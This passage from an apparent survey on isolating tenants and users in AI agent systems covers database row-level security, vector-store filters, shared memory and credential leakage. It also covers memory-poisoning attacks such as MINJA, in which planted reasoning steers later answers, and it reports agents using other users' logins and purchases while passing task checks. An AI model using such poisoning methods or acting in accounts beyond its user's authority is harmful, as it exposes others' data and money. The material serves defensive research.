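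The pretext also came in the user's own message. A manager who really wanted the comparison could rightly expect an answer, and nobody outside the company received anything. The 26 trials therefore show that an entitlement check can't keep an agent within one task, but not that an outsider could steal data. The guest notes are closer to Oscar's ticket, and only Gemini leaked data in that case.

Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal doesn't constrain which of a user's tenants the agent acts for. In the experiment, the test software fixed one hotel for each session before the agent started. Their formal argument for the production design instead sets the scope to everything in the user's token. If the support firm followed that argument literally, any ticket search by Clara's assistant would return rows from both Alder and Birch, which would count as a leak in the experiment.

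For tools that need a single tenant, one proposal is to add a tool that runs first and lists the permitted tenants. The agent selects one, and the server checks the selection. But this still leaves the decision with the model. If Oscar's ticket can change a tenant argument, it can also change the selection, and the check would accept either choice.

Removing the argument therefore adds protection for Clara only if something other than the model sets her task scope. Suppose the application uses her menu choice to fix a set *S* ⊆ *E*(*p*) before the model runs. A misled agent can then reach only the rows of tenants in *S*, here {Alder}. The application can enforce *S* by exchanging her login token for a narrower delegated token. When Clara switches to Birch, the application should also start a new session, because the old context window still contains Alder's tickets and whatever Oscar wrote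 in them.

Some products already work this way. Supabase, a hosted database service, lets developers name one project in the address that an agent uses to connect to its MCP server. The server then removes the tools for listing projects and organisations, and the tool definitions Supabase supplies for this mode have no project argument. Without this setting, the server can reach every project in the account. An agent that can edit its own connection settings might undo the restriction. The setting also separates only projects, so tenants who share one project's database still need a filter inside that database.

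*MCP Toolbox for Databases*, from the documentation for the AI application framework Genkit, describes tool inputs that the server fills from the user's token. The model supplies the search terms, while the user and tenant identifiers come from the login. This works for Ana, whose token can contain a single tenant. Clara would need a token for only the company she is working on, because a token that lists both companies doesn't specify which one to use.

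Clara may also have a task that needs both tenants, such as a report on all open refunds. The application could ask her to confirm the wider scope and then set *S* to {Alder, Birch}, but one injection could then reach both companies during that session. For simple totals, ordinary code could query each tenant separately and give the model only the numbers, so the model would never have Alder's tickets while it had access to Birch.

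### The filter in the database or in the application

Some component has to apply the tenant filter to every query, whichever tenants are in scope. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes two ways to do this. Data API builder can add the condition to each query itself, or it can forward the user's claims to SQL Server, which then filters the rows.

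Filtering inside the database usually means row-level security. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, and the database applies it to every ordinary query. Even if a tool's author forgets the tenant condition, the tool returns only the permitted rows. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database tests each row against the policy before it applies the query's own conditions. Only functions guaranteed not to leak information can run before that test. If a table has row security switched on but no policy, ordinary users get no rows.

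MySQL has no built-in row-level security, so Baig and colleagues designed a substitute with restricted views. A view is a stored query that a program can read like a table, and each of these views returns only rows within the session's scope. The application's account can read the views but has no permission on the underlying tables, so code that tries to read a table directly gets an error.

Fandaqah's production system uses the weaker option, the application module with the query builder. The module makes it hard to forget a filter, but its database account can still read every row of every table, so any code that opens its own connection can bypass the module and read other tenants' data. The researchers analysed the source code and found no registered tool that did so, but someone could add one later. They ran the restricted views only on a local copy because they didn't have approval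 to change the production database.

The module also depends on a hand-written list of tables and their properties. Three entries were wrong until an automatic test compared the list with the live database, and one of the errors caused tools to return records that users had deleted.

Row-level security may not restrict the account an agent's tool uses. In PostgreSQL, policies never apply to superusers or to roles with a special bypass attribute. They don't apply to a table's owner either, unless the administrator forces them to. If the ticket server logs in with the account that created the tickets table, the policy has no effect and no error appears. Oracle avoids this in a worked example for its own MCP server, where one account owns the tables, views and policies, and another handles the agent's requests.

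Checks for duplicate values can also reveal hidden rows, because they bypass row security. If ticket numbers must be unique across the whole service, a failed attempt to create ticket 5012 shows that another tenant already has a ticket with that number. Policies that look up permissions in another table can expose data when those permissions change during a query. In an example from PostgreSQL's documentation, an administrator lowers a user's access and then changes a record, but a query already in progress checks the old permission and returns the new contents. Faults in the database itself are rarer. Bytebase, which sells database tools, describes one that PostgreSQL's maintainers fixed in 2019. It let a user read sampled values from hidden rows through the statistics that the database keeps for planning queries.

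The policy also has to get the current tenant from somewhere, often a setting on the database connection. Microsoft's *sp_set_session_context* documents a SQL Server flag that stops anyone from changing such a value again on the same logical connection. The flag is off by default, and any user can set values for their own session. MySQL's session variables have no equivalent, so the application's account can overwrite the tenant value at any time. This matters most when a tool accepts SQL written by the model, because a misled model might then change the value the policy relies on.

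A strict filter can make an agent's answers wrong without warning. In one of Fandaqah's large tables, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so both forms of filtering hid them. Nobody saw another tenant's data, but an agent adding up that table would have reported a total from less than a quarter of its rows.

### Costs in speed and reused connections

The filter has to be fast because it runs on every query. Databases use an index, a sorted lookup structure, to go straight to the matching rows. This works well when a query compares the tenant column with a single value. But a portfolio operator is entitled to a set of tenants, and the obvious ways to test whether a row's tenant is in a stored set all pass the column through a function. MySQL then can't go straight to the matching entries and reads the whole index instead.

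Baig and colleagues tested one such function on a large production table with a scope of three tenants, and it took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Putting the tenants in a small temporary table and joining it to the data gave the same result in 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster. A plain list of tenants in the query took 81 milliseconds, but application code has to write the list, and a view can't protect it. On about a fifth of the tables, the tenant column had no index, so every method scanned the whole table.

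The production module writes the list into each query, and it became much slower for users with many tenants. The median query took about 1.1 seconds with 10 tenants but 10 seconds with 15, when MySQL switched to a different index. With 20 tenants, the module took 10.1 seconds, while the form of query that the safer restricted views would use took 1.5 seconds. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the lack of an index combining the tenant with the deletion marker, but they couldn't add one to confirm this because they were working on a read-only copy.

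Reused database connections can also expose one tenant's data to another. Opening a connection is slow, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for successive requests. According to Microsoft, when all users share one database login, the application has to tell the database which tenant is active. In Microsoft's guide for databases split across several servers, the application does this each time it opens a connection. The guide also warns that rows stay unfiltered in any database without its own policy. If a connection still carries Clara's scope when Ben's request receives it, the filter allows the wrong tenants. Ben can then see Alder's data even though the SQL is correct, and the log may show nothing unusual. Reused connections also played a part in the 2023 fault that showed some ChatGPT users other people's data.

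Fandaqah avoids this by opening a new connection for every request. Connecting and setting the scope took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. The measurement was made over a virtual private network, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to its database. Baig and colleagues had called this delay negligible but now withdraw that claim. They suggest reusing connections and resetting the scope each time, but they haven't built this. An error in the reset would bring back the leak.

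All these timings come from one company's database over three days, so timings on another service will probably differ. But any shared database that stores a set of tenants and tests each row through a function can lose the benefit of its index, which is what caused the 57-fold gap here.

### Tenant filters in document search

Agents often search documents by meaning as well as looking up rows. The service converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and keeps the embeddings in a vector store. A search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, and the agent adds them to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Closeness doesn't depend on who is allowed to read a passage, so if Alder and Birch share a store, Birch's refund policy may be the best match for Ana's question.

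Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured this at Red Hat, independently of the Fandaqah team. They created three artificial tenants with 100 documents each and ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant looked for another tenant's material. Without a tenant check, 98 to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage, and a server-side check reduced this to zero. They also ran 90 searches containing injected instructions under each configuration. Without the check, 62 to 80% of these leaked. None leaked with it, because the store applies the same rule regardless of the prompt. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

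The high rates without a check are unsurprising, since nothing in that setup kept the tenants apart. The check held against injected text, a more useful result that supports enforcing entitlements outside the model, although Arceo and Narsing tested their own framework on artificial data. Each of their users belonged to a single tenant, like Ana, so the study doesn't test what happens when a user like Clara belongs to several tenants and the task needs only one.

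Running the check in the client application stopped every leak in the tests, as did running it on the server. But a compromised client could skip its own check and call the unprotected search directly.

The timing of the tenant filter also matters. Some stores find the closest passages across all tenants and then remove the forbidden ones. This leaks nothing, but other tenants' passages may fill the list of candidates and leave few or none for the user. Arceo and Narsing tested this method and measured the share of the five expected passages that it returned. The share was 100% with 100 passages in the store, 10% with 1,000, and 0.2% with 50,000. They recommend stores that apply the tenant filter during the search, which avoids the problem.

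Application code can also get the filter wrong. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries against a separate vector store whose filter had the kinds of bugs found in real applications, and 0.2% leaked data. Filtering by row in PostgreSQL leaked none. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the simulation included, so it isn't an estimate for other services. Some vector databases have access control of their own, although the same paper describes them as having none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists products that separate tenants by namespace, by partition or as distinct objects, and notes that a vector store built as a PostgreSQL extension inherits row-level security unchanged.

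A service can instead give each tenant a separate store. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* shows an agent with one vector database per tenant and a policy that selects the right one from the context of the request. Ordinary code has to apply that policy, because anything that can influence which tenant the model names could also influence which database it chooses. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) goes further and isolates each tenant physically. No prompt obtained another tenant's data in a test run by the system's own designers. Separate stores also prevent an attack described in *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), in which one tenant crafts a query whose embedding lies close to that of another tenant's private document. They cost more, however, because the operator has to run and maintain a store for every customer.

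Embeddings need protection even when the store doesn't contain the original text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an attacker can recover the approximate content of a passage from its embedding, or learn whether a particular document is in the index. If the support firm restricts access to Birch's tickets but lets Alder's tools read the embeddings made from them, it still exposes some of their content.

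## How does one user's information reach another when nobody is attacking?

A tenant filter works only if the service can identify each record's owner. Ownership is usually clear for a support ticket but less so for a note in an agent's persistent memory. Suppose Clara and the assistant work out how Alder's order service reports partial refunds, and the assistant saves the explanation as a note. Ana handles the same refunds, so the note would help her too. But if the note also contains Clara's password for the order service, or her habit of counting refunds over the past 30 days, Ana's session receives those too.

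### Why teams pool memory

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, consider an organisation where each employee has a personal copy of the same agent. Each copy learns only from its own user's history, so it may have to rediscover a procedure that a colleague's copy has already learned. Their system, ShareMem, pools procedures and keeps preferences private. A language model condenses each user's history into reusable procedures and merges them into a shared pool. It is instructed to replace personal values with placeholders. When an agent later serves someone else, it takes the procedure from the pool and looks up the values in that person's own memory. The surrounding software determines whose preferences the agent can search.

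On recorded web pages with 20 simulated users, pooling memory across users raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over private memory, depending on the model. The test favoured pooling because no user had earlier experience of the website. When the researchers reassigned the tasks so that users' own histories covered the website about half the time, the 4.10-point gain fell to 1.30 points, and it disappeared when coverage was nearly complete. Pooling therefore mainly helps new users and people with unfamiliar tasks, and an operator has to weigh that modest benefit against the risks of shared memory.

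### One store, many stores or two tiers

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes two common memory layouts for multi-agent systems. The agents can share a single memory, which is simple but leaks private information, or each can have its own store, which prevents leaks but also stops agents from learning from each other. The same choice arises for users. If Ana and Ben have separate stores and the application uses the verified login to choose which one to open, no search in Ana's session can return Ben's notes.

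A service can also keep everyone's notes in one store, mark each with its owner and filter every search by owner. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) call this kind of restriction principal-scoped retrieval and list it among five requirements for governing memory. Its weakness, as with a tenant filter in application code, is that developers have to apply it on every path to the data.

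*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that divides each tenant's agents into groups called fleets. About 44% of searches from the wrong fleet found the protected note, while a seventh of searches from the right fleet missed it. Agents could also fetch another fleet's note directly by its identifier, because the service identified the calling agent but checked only its tenant. The developers fixed the direct fetch on 31 May 2026, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. These leaks stayed inside one tenant, so a test for leaks between Alder and Birch would not have detected them.

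Maintenance jobs need the owner check too. Memory systems often remove near-duplicates to save space, and *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes one that compared notes without considering their owners. If two tenants stored similar notes, the system kept the one it rated more important and suppressed the other. A busy tenant could thus suppress a quieter tenant's memories without either noticing. The developers have since restricted the comparison to notes with the same owner.

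A third layout has a private tier for each user and a shared tier. According to *AIM* (2026), Collaborative Memory (Rezazadeh et al., 2025) combines these tiers with a bipartite access graph, in which every link connects a user to an agent and represents a permission. At the support desk, Clara would have links to both Alder's and Birch's refund agents, while Ana would have a link only to Alder's.

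Some component still has to assign each note to a tier. *AIM* proposes a service in which a model classifies notes as private or shared and the search index enforces the result. Even a completely reliable index can give Ana a private note if the model classified it as shared.

### Notes that are right for one user and wrong for the next

A shared note can do harm even when the reader is allowed to see it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent stores something that was valid for one user and later applies it to another, making the second user's result worse. In their opening example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent remembers. When a colleague later asks about last year and means the calendar year, the agent silently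 uses the first user's definition and gives a wrong number.

They distinguish three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean, as in the example above.
- Transformation contamination changes how it processes data, for instance by rounding costs to whole numbers because an earlier user wanted that.
- Procedural contamination changes the steps it follows. In one case, a user approved of leaving out messages with links when counting activity, and the agent later did the same for someone who wanted all messages ranked.

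Yang and colleagues measured the effect by running each later task twice, once with the memory from before the first user's interaction and once with that interaction added. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the added interaction, so they could attribute a changed output to it. They tested two systems with different kinds of shared state. EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital records, stores past questions with their solutions and retrieves similar ones. It ran on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other system simulated a Slack workspace, where the agent saw the full history of everyone's conversations. The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, paired each with up to three related tasks and ran every pair three times, always with GPT-4o.

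They then repeated the tests with a cleaning step. Before the agent saved an interaction, a language model rewrote it to remove personal preferences and local definitions, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. The table gives the percentage of contaminated runs before and after this step was added.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
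| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| Overall | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the convention existed only as text, and once the rewriter had removed that text, the agent had nothing left to copy. In the medical systems, the rewriter removed the explanation but left the stored code unchanged. If the first user had wanted rounded costs, the code still contained the rounding function, and an agent that used it as a template rounded the next user's costs too.

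More survived when the agent followed the old code more closely. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries join at least three of them. Yang and colleagues think the agent copied old solutions more often there because writing new ones was harder, which would explain why rounding and similar rules persisted. A procedural convention is even harder to remove because it affects the order of the joins and the intermediate steps throughout the program, not just a single line.

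Most of the errors were hard to notice. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures gave a wrong answer and 2% gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, the contaminated code broke more often, so 41% of the failures gave no answer, which at least alerts the user.

The researchers designed every convention to cause a checkable error and chose later tasks that were related to it. The overall rates of 57 to 71% therefore measure how readily an agent carries over such conventions once they are in memory, not how often this happens in a working team. The results also come from GPT-4o, which is an old model by now.

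The result for code also matters for designs that avoid saving conversations. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that colleagues can load, with separate roles for owners, editors and viewers. A workspace contains settings, generated code and version history, but never transcripts. This protects what people said in the chat, but it keeps the kind of material that carried conventions past the cleaning step. The roles determine who may read or edit the code, not whether it suits the next person's question. Yang and colleagues suggest generating fresh code from a cleaned description of the task, but they didn't test this.

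### Another user's password in the prompt

Stored logins make the consequences easier to measure because each login belongs to one person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents whose shared memory contained usernames and passwords from earlier sessions. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for shopping, email, payments and other tasks, with 99 fictional users. Agents in AppWorld log in with passwords, and they can always look up the current user's password through a separate tool.

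The study distinguishes three events. Exposure means that another user's credential reaches the prompt. Behaviour, or misuse, means that the agent makes a call in that user's account. A state change means that the account itself changes, for instance when a new order is added. Almost every shared store would fail a test that measured only exposure, and a test that measured only task success could miss actions in the wrong account.

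The researchers first put all 763 logins from the users' histories into one store and ran searches for 414 tasks. In the main configuration, which retrieved five notes, another user's credential appeared for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. This happened for at least one app in 99.5% of tasks. Across 54 configurations of notes, queries and search methods, the rate per app ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.

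Yet agents rarely used the other users' credentials in their notes. When the notes described past sessions, DeepSeek Flash misused none in 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash misused them in 3 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. When a language model wrote the notes, neither model misused any in 60 runs, even though in one version the five notes included another user's usable password for 57 of the 60 tasks.

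### When exposure turns into misuse

To find out what makes an agent use the wrong login, So and colleagues built a stress test. They took an accurate memory of the user's credentials and replaced one login with another person's valid one. The list was presented as credentials from "my previous sessions", with an invitation to log in with them directly. The only warning was that the user name didn't match the person named at the start of the prompt. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. Without any memory, none acted in another user's account.

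The next table shows how many runs out of 35 had an agent acting in the wrong account, under four ways of writing the credential. The second column of figures gives the runs in which that account changed when the record named no owner.

| Model | Record, no owner | Account changed | Record, owner tag at the end | Session note, no owner | Session note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 10 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
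| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 15 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 14 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

Each of the seven models used another user's unlabelled record in 28 to 33 runs. Rates this high seem to require both that the user's own credential is missing and that the agent sees only one alternative. When the researchers restored the user's credential alongside the other one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. When the agent had three credentials belonging to others to choose from, misuse fell to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet.

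Ordinary search results showed a similar pattern. When the researchers worded the retrieved notes as the user's own records, DeepSeek misused a login in 8 of 60 runs when given five notes, and in 34 to 36 of 60 when given only the top note. A developer who retrieves only the best match to save tokens could therefore make misuse more likely.

Ordinary task scores did not capture all of the damage. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's account. In one, DeepSeek had to buy a pair of earbuds for a user called Andrew. It logged in as Katie, paid with her saved card, sent the order to her address and passed all nine tests. The record was even tagged with Katie as the owner at the end of the line.

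### From exposure to harm

So and colleagues link the three events in a formula:

Pr[change] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[misuse | exposure] × Pr[change | misuse].

The product rests on two assumptions. First, an agent can enter another user's account only with a credential from its prompt, so every run with misuse also has exposure. Second, the account can change only through its owner's login, so every run with a change also has misuse. Because each event occurs only in runs where the previous one did, the product is exact even if the events are not independent. The data fit both assumptions. None of 500 runs without memory acted in another user's account, and none of 675 audited runs without another user's credential changed such an account. The second assumption would fail in apps that let one user edit another's shared documents.

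Take Claude Sonnet 5 and the session notes without an owner. The stress test puts a foreign login in every prompt, so exposure is 1. Sonnet misused the login in 20 of 35 runs, and the other account changed in 12 of those 20. The rate of changed accounts is

1 × 20/35 × 12/20 = 12/35 ≈ 34%.

When the notes named their owners and stayed otherwise the same, there was one run with misuse, which also changed the account:

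1 × 1/35 × 1/1 = 1/35 ≈ 3%.

The names reduced the middle factor from 57% to 3% but left exposure, the first factor, at 1. Separate stores would have reduced exposure to zero, whatever the model did with the notes it received.

Rates measured in different settings shouldn't be multiplied together. Multiplying the large store's exposure rate (99.5% of tasks) by the stress test's misuse rate would give a high rate of harm, but under ordinary retrieval agents hardly ever misused what they saw. The stress test removes the user's own login and offers a single wrong one, so it measures what can happen in a bad case.

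The last factor also misses some harm because it counts only lasting changes to an account. It excludes most of the misuse in Gmail, which consisted of reading someone else's mail, and it excludes disclosure of the password itself. In 3 of 105 runs with owner names, the agent tried to log in with the current user's name and the other person's password. The login failed, but the agent had already sent that password to the service.

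### What an owner's name can and can't do

The worked case gives the cleanest comparison in the study, because its two kinds of session note differ only in whether they name the owner. Across both task sets and all seven models, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 account for only one of the 92, so the experiment shows little about how names affect those models. The effect didn't depend on agents matching a name to a similar email address. When the user names were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused unnamed notes in 17 of 35 runs and named ones in none.

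The position of the name may matter too. Misuse occurred in 4 DeepSeek runs and 3 Sonnet runs when an owner field came at the start of a record, compared with 23 and 28 when a tag came at the end. These versions also differed in grammar, so position may not fully explain the difference. A prompt rule telling the agent to use only the current user's credentials helped less than the owner field, with misuse in 13 DeepSeek runs and 25 Sonnet runs.

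When the memory held only the user's own credentials, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with named session notes than with no memory. Agents relied on these notes less and looked up the password more often. They did the same with unnamed session notes, so the cause was probably the narrative style rather than the names. An owner field at the start of an ordinary record avoided the extra look-ups.

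An owner label helps only if it names the right user. When the researchers labelled every credential as the current user's, DeepSeek used another user's login in 13 of 35 runs with session notes and in 32 with an owner field at the start of a record. Sonnet did so in 19 and 30. This was as bad as having no label. The owner's name should therefore come from the authenticated session in which the agent saved the note. An LLM asked to work out the owners afterwards identified 69% of them from ordinary user names, but none when the user names were phone numbers.

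Preferences seem harder to protect with labels. In one configuration, Hu and colleagues let agents retrieve other users' preferences, marked with their source and described as non-binding hints. They also identified the current user in the prompt and told the agent not to apply other people's values, but an audit of failed tasks still found agents doing so. A colleague's preferred coding style can look like good advice for anyone, while a password clearly works for only one account. Because the audit covered only failures, its rates can't be compared with those for credentials. With every model tested, sharing preferences also produced lower average scores than ShareMem's separate channel.

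The main results from So and colleagues all come from one simulated environment, mostly with notes built from templates. In a smaller test, a retail assistant had to authenticate the customer before acting. The search returned another customer's record for 86 of 115 tasks, but memory made no difference to whose data the agent accessed. Keeping passwords in a secret store that the model can't read, instead of in memory, would remove the danger earlier.

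### Models as judges of who may see what

When a service has no fixed rule for each item, the model has to judge what to share. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests this judgment with 265 invented workplace scenarios. It starts from contextual integrity, the principle that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A colleague planning a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

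Each fact in a scenario has an appropriateness label, which marks whether the task needs it, and a visibility label, which lists the people who may see it. A system fails if it uses an inappropriate fact or shows any fact to the wrong person. Every task has a correct solution that avoids both. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the appropriateness labels and 80.6% of the visibility labels.

Across eight models, a single agent that could see everyone's data and had a strong privacy instruction passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts that were inappropriate to share. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 19.3%. These figures count a fact if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for one run would be lower. Giving each user a separate agent that held only that user's facts lowered the average to 26.4% when the agents communicated through a coordinator and 19.0% when they talked directly.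 But the separate agents gathered fewer of the facts they needed. Those that talked directly found 45 to 69%, compared with 91 to 99% for the single agent.

The models were good at recognising facts that had nothing to do with the task. In the single-agent system, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of these, but it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, like the reason for the appointment, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. A model that keeps obviously personal matters out of its answers may therefore still reveal much of the information colleagues most need to keep from each other.

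Gupta and colleagues also gave the separate agents private memory stores and a shared one. The agents gathered more of the needed facts and sent fewer messages, which contained fewer inappropriate facts. But the rate of facts exposed to the wrong people rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction, because the agents had written them into memory that other agents could read. This measure counts a fact as soon as an unauthorised user's agent can read it, whether or not it ever does, so it reflects exposure rather than misuse.

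### Removing exposure or lowering misuse

In So and colleagues' survey of 54 configurations, only separate stores for each user eliminated exposure. An owner filter can also do so if the service enforces it on every search, direct fetch and maintenance job, using owners recorded from verified logins. When the researchers instead had a language model guess the owners and keep only the current user's notes, DeepSeek's misuse fell from 35 to 0 of 60 runs. This filter also left 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks with no notes, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people.

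Checks on the returned text happen after the model has already read the material. In the *PiSAs* experiments, two such filters reduced the share of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but they also reduced the share of needed facts from 97% to between 75 and 78%. A check on the final answer can also miss privacy violations in earlier steps. In *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which tested groups of agents working for a single user, audits of the output alone missed 41.7% of violations.

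Such checks are hard to evaluate because researchers often rely on models to detect leaks. *MemLeak* (2026), a study of agent memories that contain images, uses a panel of three models for this. The two judges in *PiSAs* matched the majority of human reviewers on 88.7% of decisions. A filter built from similar models would probably make similar mistakes.

| Control | Effect on exposure | Effect on misuse |
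|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each user | Removes it | Leaves nothing of other users' to misuse |
| An owner filter on every path | Removes it if the recorded owners are right | The same, with the same condition |
| Private and shared tiers | Removes it for notes in the private tier | None for notes in the shared tier |
| Passwords kept outside memory | Removes it for passwords | Prevents logins with remembered passwords |
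| Cleaning before saving | Lowers it for text, much less for code | Lowers it to the same extent |
| The owner's name beside each item | None | Lowers it greatly for credentials, less reliably for preferences |
| Instructions in the prompt | None | Lowers it by an amount that varies with the model |
| Checks on returned text | None, because the model has already read the item | Lowers disclosure but also removes useful facts |

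The support firm needs separate stores for Alder and Birch, since neither company has agreed to share anything with the other. Within Alder, Ana and Clara can each have a private store, plus a shared one for refund procedures that a person has reviewed. Names and instructions are then useful for the notes that remain in the shared store, whose contents are meant to be shared.

That store needs its own rules. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tested shared memory with synthetic users, warns that a low leak rate in tests doesn't justify omitting access control. It also calls for users' consent before their experience is shared, and for a way to inspect and delete what the system learned from them. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, includes a test of whether an agent stops using information after someone asks it to forget. Deletion is difficult when a system has merged several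 people's notes into one procedure. If Clara leaves and asks the firm to remove her notes, it can comply only if it recorded which parts of each merged procedure came from her.

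## How does untrusted content take hold in an agent's memory?

Saved notes can mislead colleagues by accident, but an attacker can also plant one to steer the agent in a later session. This attack is called memory poisoning. Suppose Oscar's ticket falsely claims that Alder's late refunds no longer need a manager's approval. If the assistant saves the claim, it may apply the rule weeks later, in a session where nobody opens the ticket.

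### From a ticket to a refund

The attack works only if the claim reaches the context window, the assistant stores it, a later request retrieves it, and the assistant acts on it. Oscar controls only the text of his ticket, so he depends on the service for everything after the first step.

Oscar first needs the assistant to read something he wrote, such as his ticket. The text can be invisible to people. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which a web page contains a hidden paragraph recommending a fake travel service. The program that extracts the page's text keeps the hidden paragraph, so the model receives it as ordinary prose. Removing hidden text would stop this attack, but not a claim that Oscar makes in visible text.

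**Storage.** Oscar needs wording that the assistant will treat as worth saving, which is easier to find if the assistant saves things readily. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), frequent writing and retrieval improve an agent's performance on long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Because the application carries out each write, ordinary code can refuse it or hold it until a person approves. The code could also block all writes once a session has read outside text. That would stop Oscar, but a support assistant could then rarely save anything, because it reads tickets all day.

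If the agent retrieves notes by searching them, Oscar has to guess what a later user will ask and word his claim so that it is among the closest matches. This is easy for a topic as common as refunds. He doesn't have to guess if the agent loads a whole file at the start of every session. The search could exclude notes from unapproved sources, but only if the store recorded where each note came from.

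The assistant can act on the false note only if it has a tool that can do what Oscar wants and the current user's credential allows it. If the payment service itself requires a manager's approval for late refunds, the assistant can't issue one based on the false note.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, combine these steps into two stages:

Pr[attack] = Pr[plant] × Pr[trigger | plant].

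Planting covers arrival and storage, and triggering covers retrieval and action. In one test by Lin and colleagues, the model GLM-5 stored the planted item in 9 of 36 tasks and later acted on it in 4 of those 9. The attack therefore succeeded in 4 of 36 tasks, or about 11%. Counting only the 9 tasks in which the item was stored would give 44%, and Lin and colleagues warn against reading such a conditional rate as the success rate of the whole attack.

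### Outsiders, users and people with access to the store

Oscar is an outsider who can't see the memory and may never learn whether the assistant saved his claim, but one message can still be enough. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a single crafted email to plant an item in the agent's memory. The item stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic, then causes the agent to leak data.

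A dishonest colleague of Ana's would have more means of attack, because an ordinary user of Alder's shared memory can ask the assistant many questions, read the answers and adjust the next attempt. Giving each user a separate store prevents this attack. It doesn't stop Oscar, because the assistant can write his claim into Ana's private store while she is working on his ticket.

The third attacker can write to the store directly, perhaps with a stolen database password or permission to edit the document collection. Lin and colleagues cite AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time after changing less than 0.1% of the stored material. This attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to save anything, so checking the agent's writes doesn't stop the attack. The operator has to control access to the store, or catch the malicious item when the agent retrieves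 it or acts on it.

An attacker with less access to an agent isn't necessarily less dangerous. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that records from tool results or other agents corrupted later behaviour more often than records from the user's own input. Oscar's ticket would arrive as a tool result.

### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., NeurIPS 2025) shows that an ordinary user can poison a shared memory without direct access to the store. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that reuse past questions and their solutions as examples, as EHRAgent does.

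In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks normal questions about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under the second. The agent repeats this explanation in its reasoning, which is saved to memory with the question. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the added text until the question looks ordinary, while the saved reasoning still makes the false link. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the poisoned memory entry and copies its reasoning.

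Dong and colleagues tested agents for hospital records (EHRAgent), online shopping and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each experiment they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions led the agent to produce the false reasoning, and the agent then got 76.8% of later questions about the target wrong. That error rate ranged from 57.0% for the hospital records in MIMIC-III to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The hospital and multiple-choice agents saved every run to memory, so they stored the false reasoning without any check.

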